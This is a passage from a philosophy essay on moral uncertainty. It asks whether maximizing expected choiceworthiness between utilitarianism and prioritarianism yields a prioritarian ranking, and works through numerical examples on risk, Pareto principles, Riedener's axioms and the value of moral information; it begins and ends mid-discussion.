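The second derivative of the average is negative below about w = 63 and positive above it. The average is still separable and continuous, but it satisfies Pigou-Dalton only among people below 63. Equalizing two people at 20 and 40 raises the score by 1.1, but equalizing two people at 80 and 120 lowers it by 1.0. Someone at 400 has a marginal weight of 2.25, more than the 1.63 of someone at 10.

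MacAskill and colleagues think that no reasonable moral position entails such a view. Perfectionists who prize the highest human achievements may come closest, but excellence is not the same as welfare for people who already have plenty. Rank-weighting can also produce such a view. Buchak notes that the formal theory allows weights that favour the best off, and she accepts that it can be rational to care more about the best possible results of a gamble than about the worst. With the importance function √p, which corresponds to that attitude, her Policy X would score 4.88 and equality would score 4. She does not recommend this weighting for societies, but someone who favours choosing from behind a veil of ignorance and is unsure which attitudes to risk are reasonable might give it some credence.

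If she has 1 per cent credence in w²/200 and 99 per cent in 20√w, the combined function is concave at welfare levels below about 1,350. If nobody's welfare ever gets that high, she acts as a prioritarian in every choice she will face. If her credence in w²/200 is only one in a million, the limit rises to about 630,000. But if the other 99 per cent is in utilitarianism instead of 20√w, the average favours the better off at every level, because a straight line has no curvature to offset the convex view.

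The theorem therefore holds without any limit on welfare only if her credence in this convex view is exactly zero. MacAskill and colleagues argue against giving zero credence even to absolute moral rules that they reject. On the usual understanding, zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, and they can imagine such evidence, such as all of one's intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. The convex view has far fewer serious defenders than absolutism, if any, but one can imagine the same evidence for it. Excluding the convex view altogether is a substantive moral judgement that already contains much of what prioritarians believe, namely that a benefit never matters more because its recipient is better off.

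The zero point of g matters once population size can vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prioritarian who thinks that a new life adds value only above level l can add up g(w) − g(l) instead of g(w). In the running example, if this level is 25 on the prioritarian view and 0 on the utilitarian view, a new life raises the combined score only if its level is above about 17. This threshold is higher than the credence-weighted mean of the two levels, which is 12.5.

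## Does the result survive when outcomes are uncertain?

So far, every option has led to a known outcome, but most real options are gambles. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to rank gambles. A prioritarian still has to decide whether to apply g to the welfare people end up with or to their expected welfare. Whether the averaged rule stays prioritarian depends on that choice.

### Three prioritarian rules for risk

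A prospect lists the possible states of the world, with a probability and an outcome for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case with two people, Carlie and Dave. In one state Carlie's welfare is 80 and Dave's is 20, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The two states are equally likely, so each person's expected welfare is 50.

The encyclopedia describes three main prioritarian rules for scoring such a prospect:

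- Ex post prioritarianism adds up g(w) over people in each possible outcome, then takes the expected value of those sums.
- Ex ante prioritarianism works out each person's expected welfare, applies g to it, then adds up the results.
- Expected equally distributed equivalent prioritarianism replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, then takes the expected value of those levels.

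With g(w) = √w, the equally distributed equivalent of (80, 20) is exactly 45. For each of three prospects, the table shows the welfare level that would be just as good under each rule if everyone had it for certain.

| Prospect | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80) | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Even chance of (80, 80) or (20, 20) | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
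| (80, 20) for certain | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The ex post rule penalizes low welfare wherever it might occur, so it scores all three prospects alike. The ex ante rule penalizes only unequal expectations, which occur in the last row. The expected equally distributed equivalent penalizes only unequal results, so it leaves the middle row, where Carlie and Dave always end up equally well off, at 50. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that only criteria of this kind avoid serious drawbacks of the other approaches. Such criteria agree with ex post criteria when we know the final distribution in advance, and with ex ante criteria when risk creates no inequality.

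Some prioritarians think that no such rule determines which choice is right. The philosopher Nils Holtug holds that the right choice depends on the outcomes each option would actually produce, and that how to decide without knowing those outcomes is a separate question. Someone who accepts his view still needs a procedure for handling risk, and maximizing expected prioritarian value may be part of it.

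### Averaging with utilitarianism

The ex post and ex ante rules are the same for a utilitarian, because the expected value of total welfare equals the sum of everyone's expected welfare. Utilitarianism is therefore the linear case of both rules, which makes it easy to average with either.

Write E for the expected value over states. With credence p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in ex post prioritarianism, the average score is

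p·E[w₁ + … + w_N] + (1 − p)·E[g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)] = E[h(w₁) + … + h(w_N)]

where h is the combined function from before. The person ranks prospects as an ex post prioritarian with priority function h would. If her prioritarian view is ex ante instead, the average is

p·(E[w₁] + … + E[w_N]) + (1 − p)·(g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[w_N])) = h(E[w₁]) + … + h(E[w_N])

which is ex ante prioritarianism with the same h. The theorem therefore extends to risk for someone who is sure that one of these rules is the right form of prioritarianism, whatever her credence in utilitarianism short of certainty.

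### The conflict with ex ante Pareto

But moving some credence from utilitarianism to prioritarianism gives her a problem that utilitarians don't have. Two principles for ranking prospects look hard to deny. Under State Dominance, one prospect is better than another if it has a better outcome in every state. Under Ex Ante Pareto, two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person, and one is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

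If a prospect is as good for a person as her expected welfare, no rule that is prioritarian about outcomes can satisfy both Ex Ante Pareto and State Dominance. One prospect gives Carlie and Dave an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80), and another gives them (50, 50) for sure. Each has an expected welfare of 50 either way, so Ex Ante Pareto implies that the two prospects are equally good. But every prioritarian ranks (50, 50) above both (80, 20) and (20, 80), so State Dominance implies that the sure prospect is better.

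An ex post prioritarian with g = √w would accept any sure and equal level of welfare above 45, so she would give up to 5 units per person from the sure 50 for guaranteed equality. A utilitarian would give up nothing. The person in the running example, with half her credence in utilitarianism and half in 20√w, applies her combined function ex post and would accept any such level above 47.02, so she would give up about 3 units per person.

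If the offer is a sure 48 for each, she prefers it to the gamble, although the gamble is better for both Carlie and Dave. She can defend this by saying that she ranks (48, 48) above either outcome the gamble could produce. Carlie and Dave can reply that she is turning down a prospect each of them has reason to want.

Even with only 1 per cent credence in ex post prioritarianism, she would still give up 0.07 units per person to guarantee equality. This will be awkward for someone who became a utilitarian because of Ex Ante Pareto, as Broome and others have argued we should. Under MEC, she follows a rule that violates the principle she found most convincing, because she isn't completely certain of it.

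She could avoid violating Ex Ante Pareto if the prioritarian view she was unsure about were ex ante prioritarianism, but the averaged rule would then violate State Dominance. When the alternative is a sure 48 for each person, she takes the gamble, even though she ranks (48, 48) above both of the gamble's possible outcomes.

Someone who finds both State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto plausible may well divide her credence between the ex post and ex ante rules. Suppose she gives each rule a credence of 1/2, with g = √w on both. The gamble scores 13.42 on the ex post rule and 14.14 on the ex ante rule. The average is 13.78, which is also the score of a sure 47.5 for each person. She therefore prefers the gamble to a sure 46 for each person, which violates State Dominance because both rules rank (46, 46) above (80, 20) and (20, 80). She also prefers a sure 48 for each person to the gamble, which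 violates Ex Ante Pareto because the gamble is better for both people.

Her choices violate State Dominance, which every ex post rule satisfies, and Ex Ante Pareto, which every ex ante rule satisfies, so no rule of either kind fits them. Her score is still a sum over people, so she can still ignore anyone whom her choice is sure to leave unaffected. But each person's term, ½E[g(w)] + ½g(E[w]), depends on that person's whole range of possible welfare levels. Giving utilitarianism some credence doesn't restore either principle. With half her credence in utilitarianism, a quarter in each of the other rules and g = 20√w, she violates State Dominance when the sure welfare level is 48 and Ex Ante Pareto when it is 49.

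### If expected welfare is the wrong measure

The conflict depends on the assumption that a prospect is as good for a person as her expected welfare, which the encyclopedia calls Bernoulli. We might deny this and say that a chance of losing ten units harms Carlie more than an equal chance of gaining ten benefits her. If the value of a prospect for each person is the expected value of g(w), with the same g that the ex post prioritarian uses, then ex post prioritarianism satisfies both Ex Ante Pareto and State Dominance.

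This helps someone who is certain of ex post prioritarianism, but not someone who averages it with utilitarianism. Suppose a prospect's value for each person is the expected value of √w. Then an even chance of 80 or 20 is as good for Carlie and for Dave as a sure 45. A sure 46 is better for both than the gamble, but the person in the running example prefers the gamble to any sure level below 47.02. She now violates Ex Ante Pareto by taking too much risk on their behalf.

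She can satisfy both principles only if the expected value of h(w) measures how good each person's prospects are for that person. But h depends on her credences, so what is good for Carlie would depend on how confident somebody else is in utilitarianism, which is hard to believe.

### Why a prioritarian ranking is not enough

The expected equally distributed equivalent rule causes a problem even when there is no risk. With g = √w, an outcome's equally distributed equivalent is the square of the average √w. The rule therefore ranks risk-free outcomes exactly as ex post prioritarianism does, but it assigns different gaps in value between them, and MEC uses those gaps.

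Suppose she has credence 1/2 in utilitarianism, which she measures by mean welfare, and 1/2 in a view that measures value by the equally distributed equivalent. For N people, her score is

½·(w₁ + … + w_N)/N + ½·[(√w₁ + … + √w_N)/N]²

Let m be the average of √w over everyone, where w is a person's welfare level. The marginal weight of a small benefit to someone at level w is proportional to 1 + m/√w, so the weight depends on other people's welfare through m. Suppose one person is at level 25, another is at 100, and a third is at a level that the choice won't affect.

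| Third person's level | Average √w | Weight at 25 relative to 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 1.33 |
| 400 | 11.67 | 1.54 |

She can give either 1 unit to the person at 25 or 1.4 units to the person at 100. She helps the better-off person when the third person is at 0 and the worse-off person when the third person is at 400. Her choices violate separability, so no prioritarian function fits them, even though the utilitarian and prioritarian rankings she divides her credence between are both separable.

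The third person could be long dead. Parfit objected that average utilitarianism could make the decision to have a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, when Egyptology surely has no bearing on that decision. The encyclopedia extends his objection to any ranking of outcomes that violates separability, and the objection applies here too.

This way of measuring value seems to offer a natural scale between the views, as rank-weighting did, because one more unit for everyone in an equal population raises both scores by one. But the two views then agree about small benefits at the equally distributed equivalent, which changes with the population. It is 25 when the third person is at 0 and about 136 when the third person is at 400. Setting the views' units equal at average welfare made the theorem fail for the same reason.

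We can now say exactly which measure the theorem needs. Suppose her prioritarian view gives an outcome the value F(g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)), where F is some smooth increasing function. Every such F yields the same ranking of outcomes. If her utilitarian view adds up welfare, her combined marginal weight for someone at level w is

p + (1 − p)·F′·g′(w)

where F′ is the slope of F at the total of everyone's g(w). If the slope varies, a change in a third person's welfare changes the weight of someone at 25 relative to someone at 100. The relative weight stays fixed only if F is a straight line. The prioritarian view must therefore measure value by the sum of g(w) itself, give or take a change of unit and zero point.

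Attitudes to risk can help settle which measure is right. Suppose a prioritarian values a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes. If she ranks gambles by the ex post rule, she must measure outcomes by the sum of g(w). If she ranks them by the expected equally distributed equivalent, she must measure outcomes by the equally distributed equivalent. Two prioritarians may therefore rank all certain outcomes the same way but measure their value differently. Someone unsure about utilitarianism will then make different choices depending on which of the two she takes seriously, even when no risk is involved.

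The ex ante prioritarian can't give this reason, because she doesn't value gambles at the expected value of their outcomes. She ranks prospects by the sum of g over people's expected welfare, but the square of that sum gives the same ranking. Of the two, only the sum yields a prioritarian rule when averaged with utilitarianism. To use the earlier result, she has to claim that the sum also measures how much better one prospect is than another, and she needs some other reason for that claim.

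*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that if an expected equally distributed equivalent rule lets us ignore the dead, it must either be utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

The geometric mean of welfare is the equally distributed equivalent for g(w) = ln w. A dead person's welfare multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so it can't change the ranking. But if we average the geometric mean with mean welfare, the dead person's welfare can affect the ranking. With equal credence in the two views, a benefit to a living person at 25 counts 1.27 times as much as the same benefit to one at 100 if the dead person lived at 0.4, and 2.5 times as much if the dead person lived at 400.

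### Expected value of what?

Risk also makes MEC ambiguous. In *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian accept that a morally uncertain person should maximize expected value, but ask what she should take the expected value of. She might average the values that her views give to an option as a whole, including its risk, or the values that they give to its possible outcomes. Dietrich and Jabarian name four versions of MEC and also call two of them ex ante and ex post. Here the terms describe whether she averages before or after resolving her factual and moral uncertainty, not where a prioritarian applies g.

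In their example, two views have equal credence. Both are risk-averse about value, so on each view an even chance of a result worth 4 or 0 is worth 1. One option has a certain outcome that is worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other, so the only risk is moral. The other option has an even chance of an outcome worth 4 on both views or one worth 0 on both, so the only risk is factual.

| Version | What each view evaluates | Value with moral risk only | Value with factual risk only |
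|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | The option | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-Post | Each possible outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-Ante | The full range of possible values, with their probabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | For each outcome, the range of values it might have | 1 | 2 |

The Standard version is MEC as we have used it so far. It applies the views' risk aversion to factual risk, then takes a plain average across the views, so it does not penalize moral risk. The Reverse version penalizes moral risk but not factual risk. The Ex-Ante version penalizes both, and the Ex-Post version penalizes neither.

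This is a problem for one of the main arguments for MEC. MacAskill and Ord used their chicken case to argue that we should use the same decision rule for factual and moral doubt. In Dietrich and Jabarian's example, the Standard version gives one option twice the value of the other only because its risk is moral rather than factual. If MacAskill and Ord's argument is sound, it supports the Ex-Ante or Ex-Post version here, not the version they defend.

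Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the versions agree if and only if she is certain that value is expectational, meaning that on every view she gives positive credence, a risky option's value is the expected value of its outcomes. They call this the vNM Hypothesis, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Utilitarianism meets the condition, and so does ex post prioritarianism if it measures outcomes by the sum of g(w). Someone who gives credence only to these views can use any version, and she will rank prospects as an ex post prioritarian would. But Dietrich and Jabarian think few people would be completely certain that value is expectational, because philosophers and economists have argued about it since a debate between John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen.

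If she isn't certain, her choice of version can affect the theorem even for outcomes that involve no factual risk. Suppose that her utilitarian and prioritarian views both handle risky value by averaging the square roots of the possible values and squaring the result. This gives an even chance of 4 or 0 a value of 1, as in their example. On the Standard and Ex-Post versions, a certain outcome still gets the average of U, its total welfare, and P, its total of 20√w. On the Ex-Ante and Reverse versions, it gets

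(½√U + ½√P)²

which is no longer a sum over people. For the people at 25 and 100, the relative weight of the worse-off person is 1.39 if the third person is at 0 and 1.46 if the third person is at 400. Separability fails again, this time because she is averse to moral risk. The formula also makes her ranking depend on where each view sets its zero, which makes no difference on the Standard version.

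There is a case for accepting this result. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defended the theory that is impartial to all risk. That theory follows the person's own beliefs about how to treat risk, whereas other theories impose an attitude on her. The 2019 paper doesn't choose between versions, but it calls this impartiality a natural default. Someone who is sure that we should be risk-averse about value, and who extends that attitude to her moral doubt, should not expect to act as a prioritarian.

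Ex ante prioritarianism doesn't fit their framework. They assume that a view gives two options the same value if, on that view, the options have the same chances of leading to the same values. They say this assumption is compatible with most or all of the theories one would naturally want to consider. But with g = √w, an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80) and a certainty of (80, 20) are both sure to lead to an outcome worth 13.42. The ex ante prioritarian values the gamble at 14.14 and the certain outcome at 13.42, because the gamble gives Carlie and Dave equal expectations.

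According to ex ante prioritarianism, it matters who might get what, and a list of possible values and their probabilities leaves this out. The Ex-Ante and Reverse versions require evaluating such a list according to each view, so they have no definite answer when someone gives ex ante prioritarianism some credence.

The Standard and Ex-Post versions still work, but they rank some options differently. Suppose she divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and ex ante prioritarianism with g = 20√w, and compares the gamble with a sure 48 for each person. Both views rank the gamble higher, and so does the Standard version. The Ex-Post version averages the values of outcomes, which makes her an ex post prioritarian with the combined function h. She would then choose the sure 48, even though both views rank it lower.

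## Is acting on the average the same as believing in moderate prioritarianism?

Nora, the person in the running example, has half her credence in utilitarianism and half in the prioritarian view 20√w. Vera is certain that h(w) = 0.5w + 10√w is the correct priority function. She believes that a small benefit to someone at 25 matters exactly 1.5 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. Nora believes that it matters either the same amount or twice as much, but doesn't know which. If both apply their priority functions ex post, they rank every outcome and every gamble the same way.

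So Nora and Vera will give the same answer today about which of two policies to adopt. But they would react differently to a new argument, they have different reasons to study moral philosophy, and they disagree about whether the policy they both choose is really the best one.

### The case for welcoming the agreement

Nora's choices are consistent despite her doubts, because her ranking comes from a single sum and is therefore complete and transitive. She can do anything with h that Vera can, such as working out an equally distributed equivalent. She can also use the same procedure for moral questions she has settled and those she hasn't.

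Nora also accepts any ranking her two views share, so her credences matter only when the views conflict. If one view is indifferent, she follows the other. MacAskill and Ord defend this with the case of Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. Jane is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't certain. They think ordering the foie gras would clearly be a mistake, because nothing counts in its favour and something may count in favour of the risotto. Nora is in Jane's position whenever she considers a Pigou-Dalton transfer, because the utilitarian view is indifferent to it and the prioritarian view supports it.

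The philosopher Brian Weatherson gives an opposing case. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, and thinks there is only a small chance that appreciating beauty would be good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he just walks home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit would take time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. If he had two equally long routes home and one went past great architecture, they think he should take that one. Someone who still sees nothing wrong with taking the other route will also be unpersuaded by the case of Jane, and may think that Nora has no reason to favour the transfer.

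### Riedener's argument for a weighted sum

Many rules respect agreement between views without averaging them. In *Uncertain Values* (2021), Stefan Riedener says that maximizing expected value is not self-evident and needs an argument. He gives one in *An Axiomatic Approach to Axiological Uncertainty* (2020), where he asks how to rank options when we are unsure which axiology is true. An axiology is a theory of which options are better than others.

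His theorem involves three kinds of gamble:

- Ordinary gambles over outcomes, which each axiology ranks.
- Gambles whose result depends on which axiology is true. Riedener imagines a demon who builds a button that makes an animal suffer if a certain axiology is true and does nothing if it is false.
- Gambles that also stipulate how probable each axiology is. We might imagine that God picked the true axiology with a quantum device whose odds we know.

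Every ranking of these gambles must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy Independence, which requires that if one gamble is better than another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportions leaves the first mixture better than the second. Continuity requires that if a is better than b and b is better than c, some mixture of a and c is better than b and another is worse than b.

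Two further conditions connect the rankings. Under the Pareto condition, one option is better than another if it is at least as good on every axiology with positive probability and better on at least one of them. If the two are equally good on all of them, they are equally good overall. Under the Consistency axiom, any difference between her rankings of the second and third kinds of gamble must come only from the probabilities.

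It follows that she ranks options by adding up the values that the axiologies assign to them, weighted by the axiologies' probabilities. In Nora's case, the proof starts with gambles that have stipulated probabilities. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, she must assign a number to each pair of an axiology and an outcome, and rank these gambles by the expected number. When utilitarianism is certain, the Pareto condition makes her ranking match the utilitarian one, so the numbers for the utilitarian pairs must be total welfare in some unit. Similarly, the numbers for the ex post prioritarian pairs must be the total of √w in some unit. Consistency lets her use the same numbers for gambles without stipulated probabilities, and a theorem by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler then gives her a unique set of credences as the weights.

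So if Nora accepts the axioms and takes only these two views seriously, she must rank outcomes as some prioritarian would. But the axioms don't determine which one, because they don't settle how the two views' units of value compare. Suppose God's device gave each view an even chance. One gamble gives a unit of welfare to someone at 100 only if utilitarianism is true, and another gives it to the same person only if prioritarianism is true. If Nora is indifferent between them, her reference level is 100. Someone else could also satisfy every axiom but prefer the second gamble, becoming indifferent only when the recipient is at 400, her reference level.

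The axioms also leave Nora's credences open. Once the device has fixed the units, we can ask her about the same two gambles without it, so that her answers depend on her own uncertainty. If she is still indifferent, her credences are equal. If she would need three units in the second gamble to match one in the first, her credence in utilitarianism is 3/4. Both answers fit the axioms.

Riedener uses the theorem to explain what it means to compare value between axiologies. On his account, saying that a benefit matters twice as much on one view as on the other describes how such gambles rank. This answers sceptics who think the comparison is meaningless. But Nora would have to rank the gambles before she could learn the scale from them, and she may have no idea how to rank them.

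The theorem also covers only axiologies that themselves satisfy the axioms. Ex ante prioritarianism violates Independence, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With g(w) = √w, the outcome (81, 20) is slightly better than (20, 80). If we mix each half and half with (81, 20), Independence implies that (81, 20) for sure is better than an even chance of (81, 20) or (20, 80). But an ex ante prioritarian prefers the gamble, since it gives the two people nearly equal expectations. Completeness is easier to give up. *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener 2015) extends the approach to axiologies that we cannot compare precisely.

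### How would a new argument affect them?

Suppose Nora and Vera both hear an argument that they would be three times as likely to encounter if prioritarianism were right as if utilitarianism were. (Perhaps it is a thought experiment whose result most people find obvious.) Nora's odds on prioritarianism rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so her credence in it rises from 1/2 to 3/4. For her, a benefit to the person at 25 now counts 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75 times as much as an equal benefit to the person at 100.

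Vera still uses 1.5. She is certain of h, so her credence in it stays at 1 whatever argument she hears.

Nobody should be that certain, but Vera's view would hardly change even if she had some doubt. Suppose she has 98 per cent credence in h, 1 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in 20√w. Suppose also that the argument is twice as likely on h as on utilitarianism, and three times as likely on 20√w as on utilitarianism. After she hears it, her credence in h is still 98 per cent, while her credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.5 per cent and her credence in 20√w rises to 1.5 per cent. Her relative weight for the person at 25 rises from 1.5 to 1.505.

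So the two friends may make different choices from now on. If they can give 1 unit to the person at 25 or 1.6 units to the person at 100, both would have helped the better-off person yesterday. Today Vera still would, but Nora would help the worse-off person, because her combined function is now 0.25w + 15√w. Someone who had watched her choices and assumed she was convinced of h would think she had changed her moral theory overnight, when she had only become more confident in a view she already took seriously.

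### Is it worth finding out first?

Now suppose Nora is choosing between 1 unit of welfare for the person at 25 and 1.4 units for the person at 100, and could learn which view is true before deciding. To measure the value of learning this, we can count a unit of welfare for someone at 100 as worth 1, which it is on both of her views.

If she decides now, she helps the person at 25, which has an expected value of 1.5. Suppose she learns the truth first. There is an even chance that it is utilitarianism, in which case she helps the person at 100 instead, which is worth 1.4. If it is prioritarianism, she helps the person at 25, which is worth 2. The average is 1.7, so learning the truth is worth 0.2. She should be willing to give up nearly 0.2 units of welfare for someone at 100 to find out.

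Vera would pay nothing. She already believes the options are worth 1.5 and 1.4, and she doesn't expect to learn anything that would change her mind.

MacAskill and colleagues use the same method to value moral information, their term for an argument, an experience or anything else that should change someone's moral beliefs. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision someone would make with the information, minus that of the decision they would make without it. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value. Nora would therefore gain nothing from learning the truth if the person at 100 stood to get 0.9 or 2.5 units, because her views agree with each other in both cases. She would gain most, 0.25, if that person stood to get 1.5 units, because she would then be indifferent between the options.

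She can't expect to learn the truth for certain, though. Suppose she can consult a source that identifies the correct view with probability r, whichever view that is. If the source identifies utilitarianism as correct, her credence in prioritarianism falls to 1 − r. She switches to the person at 100 only if this is below 0.4, so the source is useless to her unless r is above 0.6. For higher values of r, consulting it is worth 0.5r − 0.3, which is 0.15 when r is 0.9 and 0.075 when r is 0.75.

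Resolving moral uncertainty can be worth a lot of money. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the head of a foundation has to choose between a $10 million grant for malaria nets and one for campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99 per cent sure that a cage-free life for a hen has no value, but has 1 per cent credence that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. Every $100 buys one such human year or gets 3,800 hens out of cages. The nets are better given her current beliefs, but the campaigns would do 38 times as much good if cage-free life does have that value. Learning the truth would be worth $3.7 million to her. If she thinks that philosophical argument leads to the right answer on such questions 90 per cent of the time, using it is worth $2.3 million. At 75 per cent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because no result would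 change her grant.

Riedener's thesis points out that even waiting to do moral philosophy is a decision under moral uncertainty. Nora can include it among her options and apply MEC as usual, but h doesn't help her evaluate it. If she studies first and learns the truth, the person at 100 gets 1.4 units if utilitarianism is true, and the person at 25 gets 1 unit if prioritarianism is true. The result depends on which view is true, as it does when someone presses the demon's button. Riedener discusses the worry that such gambles are unnatural and answers that they are at least possible. Studying ethics before deciding is a much more ordinary example than the demon's button.

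To score this option, Nora needs the utilitarian value of what she would do if utilitarianism were true, the prioritarian value of what she would do if prioritarianism were true, and her credence in each view. She can't get these from h, so the result that she acts as a prioritarian with the function h holds only for options whose effects don't depend on which moral view is correct.

### The same ranking for different reasons

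The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes prioritarianism as a ranking of outcomes from prioritarianism as a way of justifying such a ranking. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself could accept the ranking h gives, because the Decomposition Theorem lets her write it as total welfare minus a measure of inequality. She would justify helping the person at 25 by pointing to the gap between that person and the one at 100, while Vera would point to how badly off the person at 25 is.

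Philosophers disagree about how much such differences matter. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter and how those properties weigh against each other. Two theories can differ in both respects and still permit the same acts. Dietrich and List compare this with scientific theories that explain the same observations in different ways. Some people think a scientific theory only has to fit the observations, and Jamie Dreier similarly thinks not much is at stake between moral theories that permit the same acts. Douglas Portmore replies that a moral theory should also identify what makes acts right. Dietrich and List side with Portmore, at least for anyone who thinks moral reasons matter.

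Nora and Vera also disagree about which acts are right. Here are three ways to distribute welfare between two people.

| Option | Welfare levels | Utilitarian value | Value on 20√w | Value on h |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 and 289 | 298 | 400 | 349 |
| B | 25 and 256 | 281 | 420 | 350.5 |
| C | 121 and 121 | 242 | 440 | 341 |

Both friends choose B. Vera thinks B is the best option. Nora is certain it isn't, because A is best if utilitarianism is true and C is best if prioritarianism is true. She chooses B because it is a close second to A on the utilitarian view and halfway between A and C on the prioritarian one.

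Nora's position is like that of Susan, the doctor who splits the vial between Anne and Charlotte although both of her views imply that this is wrong. MacAskill and Ord use that case against Jacob Ross, who suggested that a morally uncertain person should ask which theory to accept, meaning which theory's recommendations to follow. They answer that Susan shouldn't accept any of the theories she finds credible, since none of them recommends splitting the vial. Nora could copy Vera's choices by accepting h in Ross's sense, but h isn't a theory Nora finds credible either, since she thinks moderate prioritarianism is false.

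Riedener distinguishes an option's value, which is how good it is according to the true axiology, from its uncertainty-relative value, which is how good it is in light of someone's doubts about which axiology is true. If a pill might relieve a mild pain or might be poison, giving it to someone can be a bad idea even if it is in fact a painkiller. Vera uses h to measure value, while Nora uses it to measure uncertainty-relative value. Nora can therefore use h without contradicting herself, even though she is sure that it gives the wrong relative value for some benefits.

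Vera and Nora would justify the same decision differently to the people it affects. Suppose the person at 100 asks why she didn't get the 1.4 units. Vera would say that a smaller benefit to the other person was worth more. Nora can't say that, because she thinks the smaller benefit was just as likely to be worth less. She would have to say that she might well have chosen wrongly, but that the alternative risked a larger moral loss (0.6 rather than 0.4).

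### Can we work out someone's beliefs from her rule?

If all we know about someone is that she ranks outcomes by h, we can't tell whether she is like Nora or like Vera. She may be like neither. Consider Iris, who divides her credence equally between two prioritarian views with these priority functions:

0.75w + 5√w and 0.25w + 15√w

Her average is 0.5w + 10√w, so she ranks outcomes exactly as the other two do. But she has no credence in utilitarianism, 20√w or h. She thinks a benefit to someone at 25 is worth either 1.25 or 1.75 times as much as one to someone at 100.

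There are infinitely many such pairs. If d(w) is any function whose slope and curvature are everywhere smaller in size than those of h, then h + d and h − d are both strictly increasing and strictly concave, and someone with equal credence in them will act on h. Iris's views come from d(w) = 0.25w − 5√w. We could split each view again in the same way, or use unequal credences.

The people in the next table all use h today. They then hear an argument that they were three times as likely to hear if the more inequality-averse of the views they are unsure between is true. The last column shows how much learning the true view would have been worth to them before the argument, when choosing between 1 unit at 25 and 1.4 units at 100.

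| Person | Possible weights at 25 relative to 100 | Weight before the argument | Weight after the argument | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vera | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Iris | 1.25 or 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.075 |
| Nora | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.2 |

We can infer a little from h if we know the scale. Credence in utilitarianism sets a minimum for everyone's marginal weight. On the running example's scale, that minimum is 0.5 for h, so nobody who acts on h can have more than 50 per cent credence in utilitarianism. If we don't know the scale, we can't infer even this limit, because a larger multiplier on √w can offset a higher credence in utilitarianism.

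Economists face the same problem when they try to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If a dollar might be worth more to someone in one situation than in another, her bets reveal only the probability of each situation multiplied by the value of a dollar there. Karni and Schmeidler solved this problem by also considering how she would rank bets with stipulated probabilities. Riedener relies on their solution, which is why his theorem gives Nora a unique credence in each view. But the theorem requires her rankings of gambles on which view is true and a list of the views she takes seriously, and we can't get either from her ranking of ordinary outcomes.

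### Does a decision rule have to record its grounds?

A defender of averaging can reply that a decision rule need not preserve the beliefs behind it. A lottery ticket with an even chance of $10 and another with a 1 per cent chance of $500 are both worth $5 on average. We can't recover the odds from the $5 figure, but it is still the right one to use if only the average payout matters. Someone who later learns more about the draw can go back to the odds and work out a new figure. Similarly, after hearing the argument, Nora can update her credences and compute a new combined function. Before choosing, she can also compare acting now with studying first. She still has her credences and her two views, and she uses h only to compare outcomes in the meantime.

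I think this reply succeeds as a defence of MEC. MEC gives the right results in both examples, as long as Nora applies it to her views and credences rather than to h. A rule that made her believe h would be worse, since she has no evidence for it. The reply also explains why she and Vera should agree about today's choice despite their different reasons. If all the options have known effects and there is no time to learn more, Dreier's attitude seems reasonable, so a bystander who only cares which policy is chosen needn't ask whether Nora or Vera is choosing.

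But the reply assumes that whoever uses h also has access to the beliefs it came from. Suppose Nora sets up a trust to distribute money after her death, and she tells the trustee to use h but doesn't mention her doubts. The trustee will then treat her as if she had been Vera. He will ignore the argument that would have led Nora to give the person at 25 a weight of 1.75, and he will see no point in giving up anything to find out whether utilitarianism is true, even when Nora would have given up almost 0.2 units. If he later discovers that nearly all philosophers reject utilitarianism, he will still give it half the weight, because that weight is built into h.

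To avoid this, Nora would need to leave him both of her views, her credence in each, and the reference level at which she took them to agree, as well as the function. He could then update her credences in light of new arguments and decide when it was worth asking for advice. He could also tell the people who received less that Nora had not been sure they should receive less.

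## What happens under rules that do not average?

Suppose Nora, who has half her credence in utilitarianism and half in 20√w, must choose one of three policies:

- X gives 1 unit of welfare to the person at 25.
- Y gives 1.4 units to the person at 100.
- Z gives 0.7 units to the person at 25 and 0.55 units to the person at 100.

If we treat these benefits as small, a unit for the person at 25 is worth 1 on the utilitarian view and 2 on the prioritarian view. A unit for the person at 100 is worth 1 on both.

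| Policy | Utilitarian score | Prioritarian score | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Y | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
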